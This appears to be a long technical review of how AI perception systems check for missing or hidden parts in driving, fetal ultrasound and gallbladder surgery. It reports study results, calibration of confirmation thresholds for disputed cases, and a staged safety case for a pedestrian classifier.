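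A class-free layer also cannot predict what an object will do next. A car at 30 mph takes about 2.2 seconds to stop if it needs 0.3 seconds to start braking and then decelerates at 7 m/s². In that time, someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.3 metres. If the layer treats everything within 3.3 metres of the car's path as a possible pedestrian, the car will brake for litter bins and lamp posts, but if it treats stationary objects as fixed, the car will not brake for a person about to step off the kerb.

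Predicting an object's movement depends on its class, and *CANMOT* (2026) models motion uncertainty separately for each class. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), pedestrians are walking along the pavement 25 metres ahead. The planner compares possible paths while allowing for a small chance that a pedestrian enters the road, which it would have no reason to do for a row of bins.

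### Finding where an unseen object would matter

A car can save time by looking closely only where the result could change what it does. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find those places by adding hypothetical objects to the planner's input.

Their method first runs a detector on a low-resolution image, and the planner chooses a provisional action: keep going, slow down or brake hard. The method then inserts one imaginary object at a time at points on a grid. If S is the detected scene and π(S) is the planner's action, the sensitive locations are

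Z(S) = {x : π(S plus an object at x) ≠ π(S)}

The method also lists the detections that the current action depends on, since one of them may be false. It runs the detector at higher resolution on the image regions that cover these detections and the sensitive locations, updates the scene and repeats the process. When no new region needs checking, the car takes the current action.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that this gives the same action as a high-resolution check of the whole image, under four conditions:

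- Objects that would not change the action individually must not change it together.
- The action must not depend on any detection that the method leaves unchecked.
- The detector must give the same results on a cropped region as on the whole image.
- The checked regions must contain every real object at a sensitive location.

The first two hold exactly for certain planners, including one that brakes for whichever object requires the most braking. The other two hold only approximately on real images, and the system does not check them while driving.

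The table compares the method with a high-resolution check of the whole image on three driving datasets. The low-resolution system in the first row uses the same learned estimates of distance and speed.

| Measure | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution only, same action as whole-image check | 96.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Probing, same action as whole-image check | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
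| Whole-image check, necessary braking missed | 31% | 18% | 48% |
| Probing, necessary braking missed | 33% | 22% | 51% |
| Whole-image check, share of braking that was unnecessary | 39% | 29% | 66% |
| Probing, share of braking that was unnecessary | 29% | 23% | 56% |

Probing needs only 22–27% as many pixels as the whole-image check and causes less needless braking. But the guarantee is only that the car will act as it would after the whole-image check, which misses 18–48% of the occasions when the car should brake. Probing is also weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, the people most at risk. It found only 24–45% of those who required braking and whom the low-resolution detector had missed.

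When an object could be a cyclist or a pedestrian, engineers could run the planner once with each class. If the planned action is the same, the car doesn't need to determine the class and can use its time on other tasks. The same test works for hidden objects. Higher resolution cannot reveal a child behind a van, but if assuming a child is there would change the planned action, that is a reason for the car to slow down before it can see whether anyone is there.

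### Choosing a response in the time available

The time available is how long the car can wait before it has to brake to avoid a collision. This table uses the same braking figures as before and applies to an object that is stationary in the car's path.

| Distance to object | Time left at 30 mph | Time left at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.7 s | 3.5 s |
| 30 m | 1.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 20 m | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
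| 10 m | None | 0.2 s |

When an object is 30 metres away, driving at 20 mph instead of 30 mph more than doubles the time available to observe it again. Slowing down early is therefore useful even when the object turns out to be harmless.

The cost of each error determines how strong the evidence has to be. If p is the probability that a person is in danger, a response is worthwhile when

p > cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + harm it would prevent)

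Suppose the harm prevented is 1,000 times the harm caused by slowing gently but only 50 times the harm caused by an emergency stop with a truck close behind. The car should then slow down if the probability is above about 0.1% and make an emergency stop if it is above about 2%.

| Response | Time it takes | Cost if needless | Danger if relied on alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the set | Almost none | More cautious driving | No action may be safe for every class |
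| Slow down | Begins within a few tenths of a second | A short delay | The car may still hit someone, though at a lower speed |
| Look again | From one camera frame to a second or more | Computing time | The last chance to brake may pass |
| Stop | About 2 seconds from 30 mph | A blocked lane, or a collision from behind | The car may start moving again too soon |
| Ask a remote operator | Several seconds or longer | A longer blockage and the operator's time | The operator may not see the person either |

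Widening the set comes first because it takes almost no time. If there is comfortably enough time to collect more frames or run the slow classifier, the car can slow gently while it does so. Otherwise, it should brake for the most vulnerable class in the set. Swerving is riskier. The *Rulebooks* example draws on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

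A remote operator is too slow to prevent most collisions but can help decide whether a stopped car should move again. The Cruise crash showed that a car should stop and stay still if it may have hit someone, and only then check its surroundings again and call the operator.

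## Fetal ultrasound: when a missing structure may be the finding

A sonographer who cannot see part of a fetus can usually move the probe and look again, and has minutes to do so, whereas a car may have a second. But looking again will not reveal a structure that is absent, and detecting such absences is one purpose of the scan. *FUSEP* (2026), a set of 4,017 early-pregnancy images from three hospitals, gives the example of the nasal bone, whose absence may indicate a chromosomal disorder or a heart malformation.

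### Views defined by their structures

An ultrasound image shows a thin slice through the body, and tilting the probe slightly changes the slice. Measurements of a fetus are comparable only if everyone takes them in the same slice, so guidelines define each standard view by what it must show. Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, summarise international criteria for standard views in late pregnancy, including these three.

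| View | Must be visible | Must not be visible | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Thalamus and cavum septi pellucidi (a small fluid-filled space in the midline of the brain) | Cerebellum | Symmetrical; head fills more than half the image |
| Abdomen | Stomach bubble and portal sinus (where the umbilical vein enters the liver) | Kidneys | Symmetrical; abdomen fills more than half the image |
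| Thigh bone | Both ends of the bone | None | Less than 45° from horizontal; bone fills more than half the image |

These lists work like a class-part table, except that they also require some structures to be outside the slice. In an abdominal view, a shadow over the stomach makes a good view look bad. The kidneys should be outside that slice, so a shadow that hides one can make a bad view look good.

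The lists also vary. For the abdomen, *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (2022) requires the spine as well as the stomach bubble and umbilical vein. Some checks tolerate missing items. *Automatic Quality Assessment of First Trimester Crown-Rump-Length Ultrasound Images* (2025) accepts an image that meets at least four of seven criteria, so an image can pass even if the fetus has turned and its palate is out of view. This rule is reasonable for measuring length, but not for checking that the palate is present.

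### From outlines to a quality judgment

Lin and colleagues built a progressive concept bottleneck model, which judges whether an image is a standard view in three stages. The first stage, a part detector, outlines 13 structures and the background. For each structure i, it gives every pixel a probability pᵢ of belonging to that structure, then multiplies the image x by those probabilities:

sᵢ = pᵢ × x

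In the stomach's copy of the image, for example, almost everything except the stomach is dark.

The second stage reads all these copies together and reports 27 properties. Some are scores from 0 to 10, such as how clearly the stomach is visible. Others are yes-or-no answers, such as whether the head is symmetrical. The third stage is a small network that turns the properties into one of eight classes: head, abdomen, thigh bone or the mother's cervix, each either standard or non-standard. It also receives a summary of how often yes-or-no properties hold in pairs,

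c̄ = Σ ωᵢωⱼcᵢcⱼ / Σ ωᵢωⱼ

where the sums run over pairs of different properties, cᵢ is the probability of property i, and ωᵢ is a weight that the network learns. If symmetry has a probability of 0.9 and sufficient size 0.8, that pair contributes 0.72, multiplied by its weights.

Lin and colleagues trained each stage separately on an expert's annotations, so the final class could not influence the first stage's outlines. They used 2,666 images from a national screening database and kept each person's images together when splitting the data for training and testing.

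| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Average accuracy across the eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| SonoNet-32, an ordinary network for ultrasound views | 86.9% | 54.6% |
| Same architecture as the progressive model, trained only on the final class | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| Progressive model without the property stage | 89.9% | 63.1% |
| Full progressive model | 88.6% | 66.5% |

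The overall scores are not very informative because the classes are very uneven, with 687 standard cervix images but only 65 standard head images. A classifier that recognised the body part every time and always guessed the more common quality would score 87.3% overall and 50% on average across the classes. On the class average, which is more informative, the full model scores nearly eight points higher than the same architecture without parts, but it still gets a third wrong. Lin and colleagues did not test it separately on images from a hospital or ultrasound machine absent from the training data.

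### Tracing and correcting an error

In one head image, the first stage failed to outline the posterior fossa, the region that contains the cerebellum. The second stage scored its visibility at 0.02 (rescaled to 0–1). A standard head view should not show the cerebellum, so this error removed a reason to reject the image, and the third stage chose the wrong class. When an expert drew the missing outline, the score rose to 0.92 and the class changed. Overwriting the score directly also corrected the class.

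A clinician can therefore see the outline and the score, and change either. In pilot testing, clinicians found the outlines useful for quick decisions, but Lin and colleagues consider the scores far easier to correct.

Correcting outlines may not help much on average. When Lin and colleagues replaced all the predicted outlines with the expert's, overall accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 89.0%. Most of the remaining errors must come from the later stages or the labels, since many of the head and abdomen images labelled standard were borderline. The corrections came from stored annotations, so the experiment does not show how often a busy clinician would notice an error.

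Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, tried the model during live scans of two volunteers in Copenhagen. Two medical students saw the full explanations, including which structures were present or missing. One found the explanations helpful and the other was neutral. The model did not tell students which way to move the probe, so they swept it around until the model signalled a standard view. An obstetrician saved promising images and used the explanations afterwards to choose among them. An experienced sonographer relied mostly on their own judgment. The pilot did not measure whether anyone took better images or corrected the model's mistakes.

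Explanations do not necessarily improve decisions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could be due to chance.

### Four reasons for a blank

The cavum septi pellucidi lies between the two thin membranes of the septum pellucidum. A fetus without a septum has no cavum, so no image of its head can qualify as a standard view. A quality checker that can only label images "standard" or "non-standard" will keep rejecting them, and the sonographer may keep moving the probe to look for a cavum that does not exist.

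| Why the cavum is missing from the output | What may give it away | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is badly placed | The thalamus is also missing, or the head looks lopsided | Move the probe |
| Bone blocks the sound and casts an acoustic shadow | A dark band crosses the place where the cavum should be | Scan from another direction |
| The model misses it | A person can see it in the image | Correct the outline or take another image |
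| The fetus does not have it | The slice is correct and the place is clearly visible but empty | Refer for specialist examination |

The progressive model already outputs symmetry and thalamus visibility, which help establish whether the slice is correct. An engineer could add an output for "correct slice, cavum not found" instead of classifying every such image as non-standard. The surrounding structures indicate only where to look for the cavum, just as the windscreen indicates only where to look for the number plate.

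A single image that does not show the cavum is weak evidence that the cavum is absent. Suppose, hypothetically, that one fetus in 5,000 has no cavum, and that an image fails to show an existing cavum 10% of the time. After one image without a visible cavum, the chance that it is absent is only 0.2%. If failures are independent, that chance rises to 17% after three such images and 67% after four.

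Repeated images of the same fetus are often not independent. If 1% of fetuses lie in a position that hides the cavum throughout the session, the chance that an unseen cavum is actually absent never rises above about 2%, however many images the sonographer takes. Imaging from another direction, or at another appointment after the fetus has moved, is then more useful than taking many images from the same angle.

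Asking for another view too often is also a problem. Wong and colleagues cite an eye-screening system that rejected 21% of images in clinics, although human readers considered them acceptable.

### Why the expected structure may appear anyway

The opposite error, falsely reporting a normal structure, is more dangerous here because it can end the search. To test for it, Lin and colleagues digitally erased organs from images by filling them in with nearby texture, which should have reduced the visibility score to zero.

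| Erased structure | Ordinary concept bottleneck model | Progressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cavum septi pellucidi | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Umbilical vein | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Stomach bubble | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Outlining the structures first helped greatly with the cavum and the vein, but the erased stomach still received more than half the maximum score. In another example, the progressive model accepted an abdominal view as standard when its umbilical vein scored 0.53.

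One likely cause is leakage, since the second stage receives the copies of all the structures and the background at once. The training images may have encouraged it. When the stomach isn't visible in a routine scan, the usual reason is that the slice is wrong, so a network that scores the stomach from the rest of the image is rarely penalised. Such a network fails when the slice is right and only the stomach is missing.

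Lin and colleagues suggest setting a structure's score to zero whenever the first stage finds no outline for it, but they did not build this rule into the model. The rule would stop the second stage from reporting a stomach when the first stage found none, but the first stage could still outline a stomach that isn't there. *Automatic quality assessment for 2D fetal sonographic standard plane* (2019) warns that low resolution can make similar structures hard to tell apart, so a detector may outline a neighbouring structure instead.

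Taking more images makes this problem worse if the sonographer stops at the first one in which the model reports a cavum. If the cavum is absent and the model wrongly reports it in 5% of images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in four images is 19%. In the Copenhagen pilot, the model processed about 50 images a minute on the small computer. Successive images are too alike to count as independent, but a system that keeps only the highest-scoring image will still tend to keep the most convincing false report.

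A structure can be correctly reported as visible and still be abnormal. *Anomalies on anterior and posterior complex views in fetuses with partial agenesis* examined 22 fetuses missing part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. All had a measurable cavum, but in 20 its length-to-width ratio was below the normal cut-off of 1.5. A visibility score would not reveal this, so the checker needs a separate property for shape.

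### Evidence from abnormal fetuses

A missing structure is also only the start of a diagnosis. *Antenatal diagnosis of absence of septum pellucidum* describes two fetuses whose only abnormality on ultrasound was a missing septum pellucidum. No further problems were identified in one, but the other had septo-optic dysplasia, which in this child included hormone deficiencies. Czapska, Rebizant and Kosińska-Kaczyńska (2026), in *Absent Septum Pellucidum in Fetal Development*, likewise report that doctors may revise a diagnosis of apparently isolated absence after an MRI scan or an examination after birth. A part checker should therefore report "not found in a correct view" and leave the diagnosis to specialists.

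In *Poster Session 1* (2026), Morisset, Amabile and colleagues describe quality-control software that looks for 76 structures, covering far more anatomy than the 2022 model. They tested it on 34,001 images from 69 centres and compared its performance across ultrasound machines, regions and groups of patients. Those comparisons do not separate fetuses that lack a structure from fetuses whose structure is out of view, so good average results could hide the error that matters most here.

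Such tools can change practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes a quality-control system in 34 Chinese hospitals, where the share of first-trimester scans meeting the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. Nobody has yet shown that this improved outcomes for babies, and a target for complete scans could encourage staff to accept a doubtful structure as present.

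Checking whether an examination is complete separately from whether it shows an abnormality avoids some of this confusion. Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues, in *Poster Session 3* (2026), studied 1,449 examinations at a centre that introduced a tool to check whether the required heart views were complete, then added a second to flag eight types of suspicious finding. Other models learn from the abnormality itself. The model in *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* locates the corpus callosum and related structures, then classifies how the corpus callosum has developed.

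The clearest clinical evidence comes from a randomised trial by Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, in which 58 sonographers scanned 78 fetuses, 26 of which had heart defects. The AI found and saved standard views but did not look for defects. Sonographers detected 21 of the 26 affected fetuses with it and 20 without it, and the median scan took 11.4 minutes instead of 19.7.

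In the trial, Day and colleagues counted a scan as positive only if the sonographer reported a heart view as abnormal or not seen and also referred the patient to a specialist. They counted a request for a repeat scan as negative, so when poor views of an affected heart led to a repeat scan, they recorded a miss, even though the repeat might have found the defect. A study of part checkers should report referrals, repeat scans and false reassurance separately.

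Image quality was a weakness. Experts accepted 47% of the AI-selected images of the heart's four chambers, compared with 67% of those that sonographers saved. A newer selection model, applied to the same scans afterwards, raised the AI's acceptance rate to 70%. Specialists had already detected all the defects in the trial, so it provides little evidence about those that screening usually misses.

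Studies of anomaly detection often use carefully selected, high-quality images, and *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* warns that this can exaggerate performance. Such selection removes most of the bad angles and shadows that hide structures. A model could then do well in a study by treating every structure it doesn't detect as absent, but fail in an ordinary clinic.

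A better test would include three groups: fetuses with an absence confirmed by MRI or after birth, normal fetuses imaged in the same correct slice, and normal fetuses whose structure is hidden by a shadow or poor angle. Annotators would record "in view and empty" separately from "not in view". Images with the structure erased are a useful first check, but they do not reproduce the other changes in an abnormal brain. When the septum is missing, for example, the fluid-filled spaces it normally separates are joined.

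Collecting enough cases will be slow. *Prenatal detection of congenital heart defects*, the protocol for an international study, cites the rarity and variety of heart defects as one reason for the shortage of training data. Even if a model made no false reports in 22 fetuses with a confirmed absence, its true rate of such errors could be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

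## Checking anatomy before a surgeon cuts: the critical view of safety

A surgeon removing a gallbladder can clear away whatever hides a structure, while a sonographer can only look around it. The surgeon needs to do this before cutting, because mistaking one tube for another can cause lasting harm.

The gallbladder sits under the liver and stores bile. Surgeons usually remove it through small incisions, using a camera and long instruments. They clip and cut the two structures that connect it to the body, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The common bile duct, which drains the liver, lies close by and can look like the cystic duct.

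*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries. In 97% of them, the main cause was a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Poor technical skill accounted for 3%. *CasCVS-Net* (Toh, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the injury rate at 0.3–0.7% of operations.

### What the surgeon has to see

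In 1995, the surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues described a check called the critical view of safety. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should be able to see that:

- two, and only two, tubular structures enter the gallbladder;
- the hepatocystic triangle, the area beside the gallbladder where these structures run, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue;
- the lower third of the gallbladder is detached from the liver bed, a surface known as the cystic plate.

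"Only two" means that there is no third tube. While fat fills the triangle, it may hide a third tube, so seeing two is weak evidence that there are only two. Once the surgeon has cleared the triangle, a third tube would be in plain view. Similarly, confirming that a bicycle has no saddle requires seeing that the place for the saddle is empty.

Even then, blood can cover a structure or an instrument can lie across it. According to *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), surgeons also usually stop dissecting before they expose the common bile duct. The camera therefore rarely shows both ducts side by side.

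Surgeons often believe they have achieved the view when they have not. Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits that found the view in only 9–16% of operations. The review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2024) describes a different series of 1,108 patients, in which surgeons recorded the view in their notes in 80% of cases. An independent check just before the first clip could therefore help.

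### From outlines to criteria

Li and colleagues built a check that works much like a class-part table. Two segmentation networks outline the structures, and the software marks the visible part of the triangle. It then applies hand-coded rules to determine whether the image meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Rule | If the networks miss something |
|---|---|---|
| Two structures | Exactly one patch of cystic duct and one of cystic artery | Missing a second duct can cause a false confirmation |
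| Triangle cleared | No fat, and more than 100 pixels of liver | Missing fat can cause a false confirmation |
| Lower third detached | More than 100 pixels of cystic plate | Missing the plate prevents confirmation |

The first two rules treat an unseen structure as absent, which is the dangerous error here. An instrument lying across the duct may make it look like two patches, but this only causes the system to withhold a confirmation.

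On 6,000 frames from 100 operations, Li and colleagues' rules correctly judged whether the view was complete 92% of the time. A competing system also scored 92%, without ever confirming the view. Li and colleagues' rules were right in only 23% of the frames where they confirmed it. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no fail-safe for bad outlines.

Other systems judge the criteria with trained networks instead of handwritten rules. DeepCVS passes the outlines to a small classifier. LG-CVS builds a graph with detected structures as nodes and their spatial relationships as edges, and a network judges the criteria from the graph. SV2LSTG extends the graph over successive frames. *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (Xu, Luo and Chen, 2026) compares these systems with the authors' own, ReasonCVS, on Endoscapes, a public dataset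 of 201 operations. The table gives average precision out of 100 and adds CasCVS-Net's result on the same data.

| System | Two structures | Triangle cleared | Lower third detached | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | 42.9 | 46.5 | 65.1 | 51.5 |
| DeepCVS | 63.5 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| LG-CVS | 67.9 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| SV2LSTG | 66.0 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| CasCVS-Net | not given | not given | not given | 67.2 |
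| ReasonCVS | 67.5 | 62.9 | 73.7 | 68.1 |

Finding the anatomy first helps most with the two-structures criterion, the one most closely tied to cutting the wrong duct.

CasCVS-Net first draws boxes around the structures, then uses the boxes as hints for outlining them, and finally judges the criteria from image features collected inside the outlines. Toh and colleagues trained the steps in that order because training them all at once left the detector almost useless.

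The small structures remain hard to find. The detector's mean average precision is 32.0 over all six classes but 16.4 for the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle. The predicted outlines are also poor. Their overlap with the true outlines averages 46.8 out of 100 over all classes and 15.3 for those two.

The system judges the criteria surprisingly well given how poor its outlines are. One likely reason is late masking, which means that the features inside an outline come from a network that has already processed the whole image. The final step also receives a summary of the whole image. The outlines still contribute, since removing them from the final step lowered the criterion score from 67.2 to 55.8. But a high score for "lower third detached" is not evidence that the system found the cystic plate. If the system finds no pixels of a structure, it passes on a row of zeros, whether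 the structure is hidden, missed or absent.

ReasonCVS makes its intermediate findings easier to inspect. A vision-language model answers narrow questions about the outlined structures, giving a confidence and a short explanation with each answer, and a language model then bases its decision on these answers. But the language model was trained on explanations that a larger model wrote after it was given the correct label, so a fluent explanation may not reflect how ReasonCVS reached its decision.

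*SurgGraph* (Wang, George and colleagues, 2026) estimates depth to deal with hidden tissue. Where two tissues share an edge in the image, it treats them as attached if the depth changes smoothly across the edge, and as one in front of the other if the depth jumps. This distinction was correct for 82% of 1,133 pairs of tissues. But the rule for the two-structures criterion checks only that the duct and artery are visible, not that there is no third tube. The software also scales each measurement by its maximum over the whole video, which is unknown during the operation.

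### The SAGES challenge

Endoscapes is small, and Toh and colleagues propose testing across several centres as a next step. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such test so far, a competition run by SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. It used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each showing the 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. Three surgeons from a pool of 20 rated each video, marking each criterion every five seconds and for the video as a whole. Thirteen teams trained software on 700 videos and submitted it for a hidden test on the other 300.

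To measure robustness, the organisers divided the test videos by country, camera maker, imaging method and other features. They reported each system's second-worst result among these subsets.

| System | Two structures | Triangle cleared | Lower third detached | Mean | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, seven whole-frame networks | 56.7 | 85.3 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 57.7 |
| SDS-HD, outlines used only in training | 56.5 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
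| mmll, detected structures | 54.9 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| LG-DG, anatomy graph (organisers' baseline) | 48.9 | 73.4 | 54.9 | 59.1 | 50.6 |

Whole-frame networks therefore beat the anatomy-based systems, the reverse of the result on Endoscapes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using parts, because Farm uses much larger pretrained networks and the baseline learned its anatomy from Endoscapes. The anatomy-based systems lost about 8 points on the robustness measure and Farm lost 11, but Alapatt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between design and robustness.

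The robustness scores probably overstate how robust every system is. At least 17 of the 18 countries in the test set also supplied training videos, so the test is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a hospital in a new country. The organisers also excluded operations without a clearly visible operating field and those in which the surgeon changed strategy because it was unsafe to continue. In such operations the anatomy is most likely to stay hidden, and it matters most that a check withholds confirmation.

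Alapatt and colleagues write that the best systems are approaching expert-level capability. But their lower reference point is an imaginary expert who takes the minority side in every disagreement, so beating it is a small achievement. Farm was correct on all three criteria in 78% of frames.

### Disputed videos

The challenge scores individual frames, but a check in an operating theatre has to decide once, before the first clip, whether to confirm the view or ask the surgeon to verify it. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied that decision on the challenge videos. Their recogniser assesses whole frames and doesn't report parts, but the decision rule needs only a score, so a part-based system could also use it.

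Every second, the system multiplies the probabilities of the three criteria. If each probability is 0.9, for example, the product is 0.73. The system confirms the view if the product stays at or above a threshold for three seconds in a row.

A video counts as sufficient if most of its raters marked each criterion as met. Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if one of its three raters nevertheless marked all the criteria. The usual way to set the threshold is to allow false confirmations in about 10% of insufficient videos. In cross-validation on the training videos, this worked on average but not for disputed videos:

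| Insufficient videos | Number | Falsely confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 135 | 28 (21%) |
| Undisputed | 360 | 21 (6%) |
| All | 495 | 49 (10%) |

False confirmations are by definition the insufficient videos that score highest. An insufficient video that one expert would pass tends to look more like a sufficient one, so it scores higher than one that no expert would pass.

A better recogniser can make this worse. If D is the disputed share of insufficient videos, the false-confirmation rates satisfy

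disputed rate = (overall rate − (1 − D) × undisputed rate) / D

If 27% of videos are disputed (D) and the overall rate is fixed at 10%, halving the rate for undisputed videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate for disputed videos from 21% to 29%. The recogniser gives undisputed videos lower scores, so engineers can lower the threshold until the overall rate returns to 10%, which admits more disputed videos.

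Xiang and colleagues prove that, if raters are a random sample from a larger pool of experts, the most sensitive of the rules with the same average error rate also falsely confirms the largest number of disputed videos. The experimental support is weaker, because more accurate recognisers tended to make more errors on disputed videos across the 11 tested, but the uncertainty range just includes no relationship.

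Confirming a disputed video can be an error even if the video is ambiguous. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a fresh panel would reject 57% of the disputed videos that a recogniser like theirs confirms and accept the other 43%, but this estimate depends on their model of how experts vote. The criteria that the majority found missing are stronger evidence. Of the eight disputed test videos that the standard threshold falsely confirmed, five lacked the two-structures criterion and three lacked a cleared triangle.

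### Choosing a stricter threshold

The remedy is to set a limit for disputed videos as well as for the average. Xiang and colleagues start with a very strict threshold and relax it step by step. At each step, they count the false confirmations N among the n calibration videos in a group and calculate

p = P(a binomial count with n trials and a 10% rate is at most N)

A small p means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were 10% or more. A threshold passes only if p is at most 0.1 for all insufficient videos together, for the disputed ones, and for those from each of six large camera-maker and country groups. A further test limits premature confirmations, which are those made before the raters could see the complete view. The system uses the most lenient threshold that passes every test.

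With 135 disputed videos, the test allows at most 8 false confirmations, fewer than the 28 under the standard threshold. The votes are needed only to set the threshold, so nobody needs to know during an operation whether a video would be disputed.

A small group of disputed videos cannot pass even if the system falsely confirms none of them. With n videos and a 10% limit, p is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.109 for 21 videos and 0.098 for 22, so passing at 90% confidence takes at least 22. If one error is allowed, the minimum rises to 38. With no errors, a 5% limit needs 45 videos and a 1% limit needs 230. The Endoscapes development set has only 20 disputed cases, too few for even the 10% limit.

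Xiang and colleagues fixed their thresholds before downloading the test labels. The 300 test videos gave these results:

| Outcome | Standard threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed, of 39 | 8 | 2 |
| Undisputed insufficient videos falsely confirmed, of 199 | 17 | 5 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time, of 62 | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed too early, of 62 | 7 | 2 |
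| All confirmations | 54 | 15 |

The result for disputed videos is encouraging, but it rests on 39 cases with 2 errors, so the true error rate could be as high as 15%. The guarantee also assumes that the videos are independent and drawn from the same mix as the calibration set. These assumptions may not hold, because videos from one hospital resemble each other, and 21% of the test videos were sufficient, compared with 29% in training.

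The same method could protect groups defined by hidden parts, such as videos in which an instrument covers the cystic duct. Annotators would have to record what was hidden in each calibration video, and each group would need at least 22 insufficient examples.

### What a confirmation is worth

Under the stricter rule, 7 of the 15 confirmations were false, almost the same proportion as under the standard threshold (25 of 54). The rule still met the 10% limit, which applies to the share of insufficient videos that the system confirms (7 of 238, or 3%). But a surgeon who sees a confirmation needs to know how often confirmations are wrong. That share is high because insufficient videos outnumber sufficient ones by almost four to one, and the system confirms only 8 of the 62 sufficient ones.

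Two of those 8 confirmations came too early, so only 6 of the 15 were both correct and on time. With so few confirmations, the true share of false ones could be from about 21% to 73%. Xiang and colleagues also tried to limit this share directly, but no threshold could guarantee a limit of even 30%.

A missing confirmation is even less informative. Of the 285 videos that the stricter rule did not confirm, 19% were sufficient, compared with 21% of all the test videos. A surgeon who is told "not yet" in 95% of operations will probably start to ignore the message.

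A more useful message would specify what is missing. Xiang and colleagues' system can do this for each criterion, but it flagged only 43–57% of unmet criteria. A part-based system has an advantage here because it can outline the fat still covering the triangle or mark a possible third tube for the surgeon to inspect.

Errors are more tolerable in software that reviews videos after the operation. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (2026) cites an earlier quality-improvement project that used such software. The share of operations achieving the critical view rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months. Some of that rise may have occurred because surgeons knew their videos would be checked.

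### When the surgeon can wait

Abstention is much more useful here than in a moving vehicle, which keeps approaching the obstacle. A surgeon can pause to rinse away blood, move an instrument or clear more fat, and each of these can reveal the hidden anatomy. If the anatomy stays hidden, the surgeon can remove only part of the gallbladder or switch to open surgery. However, further dissection carries its own risk, so needless abstention can still cause harm.

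Waiting, like taking more ultrasound images, also gives the system more chances to make a mistake. Xiang and colleagues' limits cover a single 90-second window, and they propose running the check as a short time-out just before the surgeon uses the clip applier. If the system withholds confirmation, the surgeon will probably dissect further and ask again. A system that surgeons can consult repeatedly therefore needs to be calibrated on whole sequences of checks, including those from operations in which the view never became sufficient.

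## A safety case for a pedestrian classifier, built stage by stage

A tested threshold, like the one for the surgical check, is only one piece of evidence in an assurance case. The case must also explain why the error limit is low enough, why the test data suit the job, and what happens once the system is in use. The University of York's AMLAS method organises this work for machine-learning components.

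### Six stages and one published case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method with six stages, each of which ends with a written argument. Engineers go back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The method takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given, so a separate case has to justify them.

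*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly detector then rejects anything that looks unlike the training images. The car brakes only if the object passes both steps and a few sanity rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in the air.

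| Stage | What engineers have to show | What SMIRK's case contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which vehicle requirements depend on the learned component, and where it will operate | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, on an empty rural road in clear daylight |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable limits that capture the vehicle requirements | Six performance limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
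| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, balanced and accurately labelled images | Simulated images of eight pedestrian figures and five geometric shapes |
| 4. Learning | A justified choice of model that passes the developers' own tests | YOLOv5s, a small detector, with a confidence threshold of 0.448 |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its limits on data its developers have not used | 208,884 images, including three new pedestrian figures, tested by engineers from another company |
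| 6. Deployment | The component works in the whole system, which can detect and handle its errors | 38 scripted scenarios, a log of known weaknesses and the anomaly detector |

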